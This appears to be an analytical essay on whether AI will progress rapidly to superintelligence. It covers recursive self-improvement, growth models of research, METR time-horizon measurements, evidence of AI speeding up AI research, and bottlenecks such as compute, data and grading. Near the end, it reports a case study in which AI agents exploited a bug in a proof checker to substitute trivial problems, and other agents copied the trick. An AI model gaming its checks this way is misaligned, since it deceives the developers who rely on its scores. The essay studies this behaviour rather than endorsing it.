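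Developers can also weaken the correlation by training for one subject, as happened with the open models that got much better at mathematics without similar gains in other subjects. A single number is a reasonable way to choose between an old model and a new one, but a poor way to decide whether either can do a particular person's job.

The weights stop mattering once a system is ahead on every score. An AI that scored 6, 6 and 6 would beat a person with 5, 5 and 5 under any weights that weren't negative. Something similar happened on a small scale in chess. If Anyone Builds It's *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025) observes that there was no exact day when programs began to play at a human level, but that the day had clearly passed by the time they could crush the world champion. If AI kept improving at its weakest tasks, the argument about AGI would end the same way, without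 an agreed definition. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt this will happen, because they expect people to keep an advantage in some areas as long as human brains and AI systems are built differently. Their case against a single scale gives no particular reason to believe this prediction about how far AI's lowest scores will rise.

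## AI that does AI research

People at AI companies improve models by writing code, running experiments and deciding what to try next. AI can now do part of this work. If it could do all of it well, it could look for ways to improve at the tasks it does worst, and the improved version could then do the research even better. This is the main argument for expecting AI to go quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

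### Good's argument and its weakest step

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he argued that such a machine could design a better one, which could then design one better still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

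In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers restated the argument as three premises. The first is that human-level AI will exist before long. The second is that if it does, AI more intelligent than humans will soon follow. The third is that if that happens, AI far more intelligent than humans will soon follow. Chalmers allows "before long" to mean centuries and "soon" to mean decades. Each premise also assumes that nothing gets in the way, such as a disaster or a decision to stop.

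The argument depends most on the third premise, which requires what Chalmers calls the *proportionality thesis*, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. This could be false. A more intelligent system might not be a much better designer, or the returns might shrink. Suppose a 10% improvement in one generation allows only 5% in the next, then 2.5%, and so on. Every generation would improve on the last, but even over endless generations the total gain would be only about 21%.

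Research could also speed up much earlier than in Good's version, which starts with a machine that beats everyone at everything. AI can do some of the work while people do the rest. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, criticised Anthropic for missing this possibility in a report on the risks of automated research.

### A growth model

Economists have a standard model of research that puts numbers on the proportionality thesis. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, applies it to AI. Let A be the capability that developers can get from a fixed stock of chips, and let R be research effort. The growth rate of A is

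$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

where c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra research helps. If λ is 0.6, doubling the effort speeds up progress by only 52%, since some researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder further progress becomes. If β is 0.4, each doubling of A slows progress by 24% for the same effort.

Now suppose that AI does all the research, so that R grows in proportion to A. The growth rate then varies as A^(λ−β), and what matters is which exponent is larger. With λ at 0.6, and a first doubling that takes one year:

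| | β = 0.4 | β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research, r = λ/β | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Change in growth rate with each doubling of A | +15% | −13% |
| Time for ten doublings | about 6 years | about 20 years |

If r is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last. In the left-hand column, A would become infinite in less than eight years. This is impossible, so the model can only describe a limited period before something else limits growth. If r is below 1, AI still improves itself, but each doubling takes longer than the last, so recursive self-improvement alone is not enough for an explosion.

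Nobody knows r precisely. According to the Google DeepMind paper, the most detailed study of software research, by Ege Erdil and colleagues, was inconclusive but found that returns may be high enough for an explosion. In 2025 Tom Davidson and a colleague at the research group Forethought estimated that r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a central estimate of 1.2. If λ is 0.6, that range puts β between about 0.17 and 1.5. The Google DeepMind paper also cites a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 20% chance of explosive growth two years after machines reach a high level of intelligence.

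### How long a task can AI finish?

If the feedback has started, capability should be rising faster than before. METR's main measure of capability is the *time horizon*, which it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes in 50% of attempts.

To find it, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve of roughly the form

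$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{k}}$$

where P is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon and k sets how steeply success falls on longer tasks. If h is two hours and k is 1, the agent succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour ones.

The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can do by how long they take people. The AI itself usually finishes several times faster. The horizon also hides how much success varies among tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third.

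The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows tenfold in a year.

The growth rate is more trustworthy than the horizons themselves. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the blogger ErnestScribbler, reanalysed the data to allow for this kind of uncertainty. Plausible errors in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

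Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor isn't always equally hard, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI systems than tasks that take 2. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. This makes some of the early growth look too impressive, but it can't explain the growth since 2025, because the leading models had already passed 30 minutes by then.

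A bigger problem is that the tasks don't require knowing a project's history or choosing worthwhile questions, as real research does. They are self-contained, with success criteria that a computer can check, and the people METR times are new to the project. METR has started to test what these tasks leave out. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none of the models met the group's standard for an employee.

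Data from inside AI companies give similar results. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons with the length of real work that AI completes at OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the METR-style horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. These ratios are uncertain because Naam had to estimate the METR-style horizons from models' general capability scores. If horizons for real work also doubled every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would mean they lagged by only about 18 months. But Naam finds that the gap has been growing, which would make the lag longer.

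### The record of pretraining loss

Another measure avoids the need to choose tasks. *Pretraining loss* measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, before developers train it to follow instructions or reason. For N tokens it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it 25% would have a loss of 1.39.

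In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on the same sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as in the formula above, the typical probability of the right token rose by about 2% a year before the change and 17% a year after it.

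We would expect this pattern if AI had begun to speed up its own development, but there is a more ordinary explanation. The pseudonymous writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI solved its pretraining problem, applied a backlog of ideas and then used computing power it already had. Such a burst would end when the backlog ran out, while a feedback loop would continue, but we can't tell which is happening from less than a year of data. gw doesn't claim to be certain, but thinks METR should have discussed this explanation, which seems fair.

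Loss also doesn't reflect anything that happens in later training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Progress can therefore be fast while loss barely changes. For example, Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but o3 scored 149 on a measure of capability and GPT-4o scored 127.

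Two broad indices of capability, which combine scores from many tests, show no break like the one in OpenAI's loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's tentative explanation, that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens. Until someone tests that explanation, we can't infer a sevenfold change in useful capability from a sevenfold change in how fast loss falls. OpenAI's sample also contains only its own code, so training on more code could lower this loss without improving the model much elsewhere.

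### Are researchers getting more done?

The most direct way to look for feedback is to measure whether AI speeds up the people who build it. In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers working on software they knew well took 19% longer when they could use AI, although afterwards they believed it had made them faster. The AI tools they used are now long out of date, but the gap between belief and measurement is a reason to distrust later self-reports. The trial is also hard to repeat. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) covers follow-up work in which many programmers no longer wanted to do their tasks without AI.

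*My picture of the present in AI*, an essay from the first half of 2026, estimates that AI had made research engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast, up from 1.4 times at the start of the year. This is one observer's judgement, and Anthropic's survey of its staff isn't much stronger evidence. METR found the survey's sample too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer to one question as a "no".

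Companies can count how much code they produce, but code is only part of research. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, has tried to estimate from Anthropic's code output how much faster its researchers have become. If people spend half their time on other work, and every piece of code needs a fixed amount of that work, then producing code instantly would at most double their output. A larger rise would mean that people had found ways around the limit, or that much of the new code wasn't worth writing. Other METR researchers disagree with Kwa's assumptions, which strongly affect the estimate.

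Anthropic gave METR access to internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and let it interview staff, for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement). METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the change, and it saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration.

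Doubling the pace of progress is a lot, because in the growth model with λ at 0.6 it takes more than three times the research effort, even if progress gets no harder. Outsiders can't check the reasoning, though, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also acknowledged that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous blogger's long-running thread, offers another explanation for Anthropic's speed-up. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited that to AI doing research, because the agents of the time were too weak. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. The blogger suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning caused the same speed-up there a year later. If so, most of the doubling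 came from a new training method that people devised. This explanation fits the public scores about as well as METR's does, and it predicts that progress will continue at the new rate rather than keep accelerating. METR also saw information beyond the public scores, but readers can't check it.

### Do good ideas get harder to find?

Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the returns to research usually diminish. For example, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If improving AI becomes harder in the same way, gains in AI's research ability may only just keep up with the growing difficulty, or may fall behind.

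This is a good argument against assuming proportionality, but the growth model already includes it, as β. The outcome depends on whether research effort grows fast enough to compensate, and the chip example is encouraging on that point. Over those roughly four decades, density doubled about twenty times, while the effort needed for each doubling doubled only about four times. Since progress stayed roughly steady, 4λ must be about equal to 20β, which makes r about 5. If chips had been able to design their successors, and the design work had improved in step with density, progress would have accelerated explosively.

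Chip density isn't intelligence. Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing has often brought only linear gains in what computers can do, as with the ratings of chess programs. But whether the gains are linear depends on the scale. Each extra 200 Elo points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by about three, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Nobody knows which scale is right for the ability to do AI research, so Chalmers's proportionality thesis is undecided rather than refuted.

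### Experiments need chips

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing power. A million copies of an AI that excelled at research might come up with far more ideas than a company's chips could test. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to study whether researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. In the simpler version of their model, researchers largely can, but they can't in the version that accounts for how large the leading models have become, and so how much computing power a realistic experiment needs.

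The difference can turn an explosion into a slowdown. In the favourable case from the table, λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4. If the stock of chips is fixed, and doubling the AI workforce therefore raises research effort by only 41%, R grows as the square root of A. The growth rate then varies as A^(0.3−0.4), so each doubling of A slows progress by about 7% instead of speeding it up by 15%.

One reply is that better software also reduces the computation each experiment needs. If a company learns to train the same model with half the computation, it can run twice as many experiments on the same chips. This works for small experiments but helps less with ideas whose value only becomes clear at the largest scale, because that scale keeps growing.

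Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the findings at Anthropic rule out the strictest form of the objection. Research labour increased much faster than before, computing power did not, and progress still roughly doubled. Davidson accepts that a shortage of computing power could still limit progress later, and says that an intelligence explosion is "far from inevitable". His argument holds only if the doubling came mostly from extra labour. If it came from reinforcement learning, it would be weak evidence of how far labour can replace chips, although Davidson notes that it would be evidence of higher returns to research in general.

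### Slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt that AI will ever forecast much better than trained people, raise a different objection in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that technologies change the world only as fast as organisations adopt them. Electric power did little for factories' productivity for almost 40 years because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Even if a laboratory had a superhuman model, hospitals, courts and regulators would still change slowly, often for good reasons.

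This argument is persuasive about the economy as a whole, but less so about AI research. An AI company can start using a new model the day it finishes training, without waiting for customers or regulators, and its staff are among the most eager users. So capability could rise quickly inside a few companies while most offices hardly changed. Kapoor's point about open-ended work is harder to answer. He told MIT Technology Review that METR's results on judgement didn't surprise him. When a model chooses a research direction, reinforcement learning may have no clear signal of success for months.

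### Earlier forecasts

Forecasters have erred in both directions. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as the 20th and 80th percentiles. By March she had written *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), because METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, up from five for the previous model. The estimate was very uncertain, ranging from 5 to 66 hours. In November METR's figure for the best public models was 27 hours, close to her original forecast, though on a different set of tasks. Her correction now looks like the larger mistake, at least for public models.

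The most influential forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over AI research during 2027, and superintelligence follows within about a year. The scenario expected AI to solve 85% of the problems on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, by the middle of 2025. A commenter in *tdko's Shortform* (2025) noted that the best score was then about 75%, and it was still only about 81% in December. One co-author said at the time that progress had been somewhat slower than they had expected.

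A year later, the answer depends on what you measure. Mowshowitz calculates that a doubled pace of progress in October 2026 puts Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario. Naam finds that the tasks AI can reliably finish at OpenAI and Google are more than 100 times shorter than the scenario implies. Both could be right, because a researcher who hands over hundreds of short tasks a week may work much faster even if AI can't finish any long ones. But in the scenario AI runs research projects by itself in 2027, and that depends more on the length of the tasks it can finish than on how much it speeds up researchers. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data and expects Claude to lead research there by mid-2027. It will take considerably longer if the length of the tasks AI can reliably finish keeps growing as slowly as Naam describes for June to October.

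## Four routes to superintelligence and what could block them

In a Google DeepMind report first released in June 2026, Genewein and colleagues describe four possible ways for AI to pass the human level: scaling up today's methods, inventing new ones, combining many AI systems into a collective, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI. Developers can follow several routes at once, and progress on one would help with the others.

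### Outperforming a whole field

Genewein and colleagues would call a system superintelligent if it reliably outperformed tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and did so in about a tenth of the time. With 20,000 experts, the system would have to do 200,000 years of skilled work in about one year. The experts are limited to the technology of 2010 because otherwise they could build a superintelligence to solve the problem, and no machine could ever beat them.

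The system also has to do this in virtually every field. AI has already helped to settle a few mathematical questions that specialists had failed to answer for generations. To meet the definition, it would have to do as well at developing drugs or running a company.

Programs have several advantages over brains, and these advantages grow as computers get faster. A company can copy a trained model along with everything it has learned, while a hospital that wants another surgeon as good as its best one has to wait years for somebody to train. The company can also pause the copy, back it up or move it to a better computer. If 1,000 copies work on different cases, developers can train the next version on all 1,000 records, whereas people have to pass on what they learn through speech and writing. Brains may keep one advantage, because analog computation could in principle use less energy than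 digital.

### More computing power

Scaling is the only route with a long record to extrapolate from. In 2020 a team at OpenAI found that a language model's pretraining loss falls with computing power C roughly as a power law:

$$L(C) = L_0 \left(\frac{C_0}{C}\right)^{a}$$

Here L₀ is the loss at some starting amount of computing power C₀, and the team measured a to be about 0.05. Ten times as much computing power cuts the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much. The law can't hold forever, because some of what people write is unpredictable. It also doesn't predict what a model with a given loss will be able to do. Genewein and colleagues note that such laws have predicted the performance of larger models well in some settings and failed in others.

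A millionfold increase is less remote than it sounds, because *effective compute* also counts improvements in software. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly growth factors:

$$1.5 \times 2.5 \times 3 = 11.25$$

Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold, and better algorithms do the same work with a third of the computation. Together, these multiply effective compute by about 11 a year, which the researchers round down to ten. At that rate, effective compute grows a millionfold in six years and ten-billionfold in ten. For every copy of an AI system that can run today, ten billion could run after ten years, which is more than the number of people on Earth.

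All three factors are uncertain. One estimate puts the gain from algorithms at sixfold a year, which would double the total. The growth in spending looks hardest to sustain. If the industry spent $100 billion this year and multiplied its spending by 2.5 every year, it would spend about $10 trillion a year in five years and $950 trillion in ten, several times what the world economy produces. So spending growth has to slow well before then, unless AI makes the economy grow enormously.

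Even without any growth in spending, better hardware and algorithms would increase effective compute about 4.5-fold a year. Genewein and colleagues use a cautious fourfold. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion in computing today would cost about $1,000 in ten years. Even if no model ever became more capable, work that only the richest companies can now afford to give to AI would become cheap. The main exceptions would be contests such as cyberdefence, where each side has to match the other's spending.

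It is less clear that computing power alone could turn a human-level system into a superintelligence, because more computing power is most useful to a system that has a good method for using it. AlphaZero beat Stockfish while examining far fewer positions, because it was better at choosing which ones to examine. Genewein and colleagues point out that giving today's models more time to reason soon stops helping.

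### New ways of learning

Among other things, current models lack methods to continue learning after training ends, keep track of very long tasks and plan reliably. Many researchers are trying to add these to the existing design. Genewein and colleagues distinguish such work from a paradigm shift, such as an entirely new architecture, which they consider nearly impossible to predict. Other researchers have proposed specific replacements for the existing design.

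Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then at Meta, argued in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) that machines need to learn how the world behaves mainly by watching it. His proposed *world model* predicts what will happen next only in outline. A model that had to predict every pixel in a video of a windy street would use most of its capacity on irrelevant details, such as the movement of leaves. LeCun's network turns each scene into a list of numbers and predicts the list for the next scene. Training also has to keep the lists different for different scenes, because a network that gave every scene the same list would make perfect but useless predictions. To act, the system tries out sequences of actions in its model and picks the one whose predicted outcome best meets its goals.

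MuZero planned in a similar way, but it learned from rewards, while LeCun wants most of the learning to come from observation. His group's V-JEPA 2 gave the idea some support in 2025. After learning from over a million hours of video, it needed only about 62 hours of robot recordings to plan simple movements such as picking up a cup. But the programs that GPT-6 Astra wrote to predict the ARC games are evidence against the stronger claim that language models can't build world models. The games were much simpler than a kitchen, so LeCun could still be right about the physical world.

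David Silver, who led AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, propose a different remedy in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They want agents to learn mostly from the results of their own actions, over months or years. A health assistant, for example, could suggest changes to a user's routine and learn from their sleep and heart rate. Its rewards would come from those measurements instead of a human rater's opinion, because a rater can't reward a good idea they don't recognise as good. Silver and Sutton's best example is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million of its own.

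AI companies have already moved in this direction. Genewein and colleagues report that later stages of training, which often use artificial reinforcement learning tasks, have begun to use more computing power than pretraining on text. However, these systems still start from human text, so their success supports adding experience to human text rather than replacing it. Experience also accumulates slowly outside a computer. AlphaProof could check a proof almost at once, but it might take months to find out whether the health assistant's advice worked.

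### Many systems working together

Even if no single AI system surpassed the human level, a large group of AI systems might. Companies and research institutes solve problems that none of their members could solve alone, and AI groups could grow much faster than human organizations by starting more copies. They might also need fewer layers of management, since an AI chief executive could talk to every employee at once.

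How much copies help depends on the task. Suppose that each copy has a 10% chance of solving a problem, and that their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one of n copies succeeds is

$$1 - 0.9^{n}$$

which is 88% for 20 copies. But the group benefits only if something can pick out the right answer, as Lean can in mathematics. And copies of one model tend to share blind spots, in which case the twentieth attempt adds little to the first.

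Work that has to happen in order sets another limit. If a share s of a job is sequential and n copies divide up the rest, the job gets faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{s + (1 - s)/n}$$

If 20% of the work is sequential (s = 20%), even a million copies can't make the job more than five times as fast. Genewein and colleagues' definition requires a speedup of about ten times, so more copies could meet it only where at most a tenth of the work is sequential. For other jobs, each copy would also have to think faster than a person or find a shorter way to the answer.

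Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested when groups of AI agents beat a single agent, using 260 combinations of model, task and form of organisation. They kept the tools, prompts and total computing power the same. On financial analysis, which is easy to divide up, agents working under a coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. On a planning task where each step depended on the last, every kind of group scored lower than a single agent, by between 39% and 70%.

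Groups did worse partly because agents had to pass on everything they knew in short messages. Errors also multiplied on the way to the final answer, 17-fold when agents worked independently and about fourfold when a coordinator checked their work. Adding agents usually made results worse once a single agent was right more than 45% of the time. The 45% figure is only a rule of thumb, because the team's statistical model explained just 37% of the variation in results.

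These experiments are a weaker objection to superintelligent collectives than they seem, because total computing power was fixed and each extra agent left less for the others. Genewein and colleagues instead imagine adding computing power as they add copies. Coordination is still a problem, though. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) cites several studies in which adding agents eventually stopped helping or did harm, because the agents repeated each other's work, were too similar or spent too much effort coordinating.

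K. Eric Drexler, a researcher then at Oxford, described a looser kind of collective in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected superhuman ability to come from many specialised services, each with a limited task and budget. One might design circuits and another check contracts, while others would develop new services. Together they could do anything a superintelligence could, without any single agent pursuing long-term goals of its own.

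So far, Drexler has been wrong about specialised systems. One language model now performs thousands of services, and general models overtook specialised provers in mathematics within about a year. His point about agency has held up better, since a company can use the same model for a million separate, limited jobs without turning the copies into one agent with a plan. But an agent that can work unsupervised for weeks is worth more to most customers than one that has to keep asking for guidance, so companies have an incentive to build the kind of system Drexler hoped to avoid. Fletcher and Khan similarly argue that the important question is which combination of models, tools, institutions and incentives could produce general intelligence, rather than which model is smartest.

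### Three ways for AI to improve itself

People usually picture recursive self-improvement as AI rewriting its own code. Genewein and colleagues call this *genetic* improvement, a category in which they also include better training methods and chips. Human genes change over thousands of years, but an AI system can test a change to its design in hours.

*Memetic* improvement, like human culture, works through reusable products of thought. If one model writes a good simulator, every later model can use it, and developers can train the next model on the best work of the current one. AlphaZero went from random moves to superhuman chess in this way without any change to its basic design. Developers already do something similar when they train models on checked solutions in mathematics and programming.

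*Cooperative* improvement comes from specialisation. Einstein could not have developed general relativity if he had also had to grow his own food. When specialists do a job more cheaply, the savings can pay for further specialists. The evidence that AI improves this way is weak, because most AI "specialists" today are the same model with different instructions, and most of the gain comes from working in parallel.

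As in the growth model of research, each kind of improvement could speed up or fade, depending on whether the gains outpace the growing difficulty.

### Data, money and neural networks

AI would stop at exactly the human level only if several bottlenecks proved impassable. Genewein and colleagues think, with low confidence, that AI is more likely either to level off before AGI or to pass fairly smoothly into a weak form of superintelligence.

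The most familiar bottleneck is the *data wall*, a shortage of good text to train on. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that developers get the most from their computing power by increasing a model's size and its training text in equal proportion. The computation needed for training is proportional to size times text, so four times the computing power calls for twice the text. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, but people don't produce twice as much good writing every year. One estimate is that high-quality text will run out later this decade.

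AI can generate more text, but a model that trains on its own unfiltered output tends to get worse. It produces slightly too few rare words and unusual facts, so its successor trains on even fewer of them, and after several generations they disappear. Selecting the best output can prevent this. If a model attempts a problem 100 times and trains only on the attempts that pass a check, it learns from work that is better than its average. Simulations can supply data in the same way. A shortage of human text might therefore slow progress only slightly in mathematics and programming, but more in fields where no program can distinguish good work from bad.

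Scaling also needs money, energy and chips. Faster processors don't help much if they spend their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, which becomes a bigger problem as models grow. Greater efficiency and higher revenue are the obvious ways to ease these limits, but revenue will have to grow very fast if spending is to keep multiplying by 2.5.

Neural networks trained on existing data may also have flaws that scaling won't fix. One comes from learning to act by watching others. Suppose a model is trained on recordings of an expert who knows which of two doors hides a prize and always opens that one. The model learns that the prize is behind whichever door gets opened. When the model has to choose, it opens a door at random and then predicts with confidence that the prize is there, because it uses its own guess as evidence in the same way as the expert's choice. Letting the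 model act and see the result corrects this particular mistake. Genewein and colleagues say that such flaws, including made-up facts and obedience to instructions hidden in a web page, have become less serious with each generation of models, but they can't rule out that some are permanent.

Research may also get harder, as it did for computer chips, which needed an 18-fold increase in researchers. But if AI systems could do the research, and effective compute grew tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many of them after about 15 months. At a more cautious 4.5-fold growth, which leaves out extra spending, it would take just under two years. This argument is strong where research consists mainly of thinking, but much weaker where researchers mostly wait for experiments.

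### Can a machine form new concepts?

Language models learn from text that already contains concepts such as force, gene and inflation. They may be able to recombine these concepts but never add new ones. Genewein and colleagues call this the *abstraction barrier* and credit the idea to their co-author Alexander Lerchner.

In *The Abstraction Fallacy*, Lerchner (2026) argues that computation isn't a physical process in its own right. For example, nothing in the physics of a chip makes one voltage a 0 and another a 1. Somebody has to divide the continuous voltages into symbols, and Lerchner holds that only a being with experiences can do that. He concludes that running a program can't make a machine conscious. The DeepMind report adds that if symbols have to come from an experiencing mind, a computer can only rearrange the ones people have given it. The report's example is a model trained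 on an enormous amount of text from before Newton, which seems very unlikely to arrive at general relativity.

The proofs of 2026 provide a partial test. One of the most important results in OpenAI's October release was a proof of the *quasi-Riemann hypothesis*. Under the full hypothesis, all the important zeros of the zeta function lie on the centre line of a strip. The model proved that none lie in the outer eighth on either side. The proof needed no new concepts, although Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that mathematicians had long expected such a proof to require them. The number theorist Alexander Dunn called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

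Another 2026 result concerned how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. An OpenAI model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) reports that the model used an unexpected link to algebraic number theory, and that the mathematician Timothy Gowers called the result a milestone.

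Both results are what the philosopher Margaret Boden calls *combinational* creativity, which joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. She distinguishes it from *exploratory* creativity, such as finding a new move in Go, and from *transformative* creativity, which changes the way people think about a subject. So the two proofs are compatible with Lerchner's view, but they make the barrier less important, because recombination went much further than experts had expected.

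Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, looked for new ideas in 38 groups of papers from the October release. Some contained devices with no known precedent. One example is the proof that no program can decide which equations have solutions in fractions. The problem had stayed open because nobody could find a suitable way to define the whole numbers within the fractions, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). The model's proof does not need that definition. Xie also used a lemma from another of the papers to prove a further theorem, so at least one of the model's devices is useful beyond its original purpose.

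However, Xie found no new foundational theory that would reorganise a whole field. These judgements of novelty are provisional because they rely on AI readings of the papers and incomplete searches of earlier work. Still, they suggest that the models can invent new tools, though it remains unclear whether they could start a new field.

The full Riemann proof can't yet help decide this, because people don't understand it well enough to say what ideas it contains. Levent Alpöge has since admitted that he was joking when he said the written version was 250,000 pages long. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as about 60,000 pages.

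Some critics think this disqualifies the proof. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a real proof has to give people insight. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston's view that mathematics produces understanding rather than theorems. These views describe well what mathematicians want from a proof, but they don't show what a machine can do, because a proof that nobody can read might contain many new concepts or none.

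Mathematics is also an incomplete test, because its problems are already written in symbols, and the abstraction barrier is mainly about drawing concepts from raw observation. Andrew Ilyas's image classifier was trained on photographs that people had labeled, and it learned real patterns in them that people can't see. So a system doesn't seem to need experiences to find useful new categories in raw data, though such a pattern may be far from a concept like force.

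In 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested a more demanding test, which is whether an AI with only the knowledge of the early 1900s could come up with general relativity. He said the AI systems of 2025 could not. A fair version of the test would probably have to let the AI make observations, as physicists could. If new concepts depend on experiments, a superintelligence might discover them no faster than laboratories and telescopes can supply results. A large collective could still be superhuman using the concepts it already had.

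### Grading work that people can't judge

Training needs a way to tell better work from worse. Once systems surpass humans, people can no longer supply the right answers, and systems under strong pressure to score well tend to find flaws in whatever scores them. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 case study in which AI agents at a simulated mathematics conference had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent discovered a bug in the automatic checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to punish the cheaters.

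Chess engines can be graded above the human level because they play each other and the rules decide who wins, even if spectators don't understand the moves. In mathematics, Lean can check proofs automatically. Nobody has an equivalent for general intelligence. Developers could have AI systems set problems for each other, or judge a system by its contribution to science, but scientific successes are rare and take a long time to become clear, so they make a poor training signal.

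Of the seven bottlenecks, this one may matter most, because solving several of the others depends on it. Developers need a reliable check to select good AI-generated data. Collectives of AI copies need one to choose among their answers, and self-improving systems need one to test whether each change helped. Where answers remain hard to check, AI may advance much more slowly than it has in mathematics.

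### Slowing down on purpose

Governments or companies could also decide to hold AI back, perhaps after an accident. Genewein and colleagues expect economic and military competition to discourage this, since any country or company that slows down alone may fall behind.

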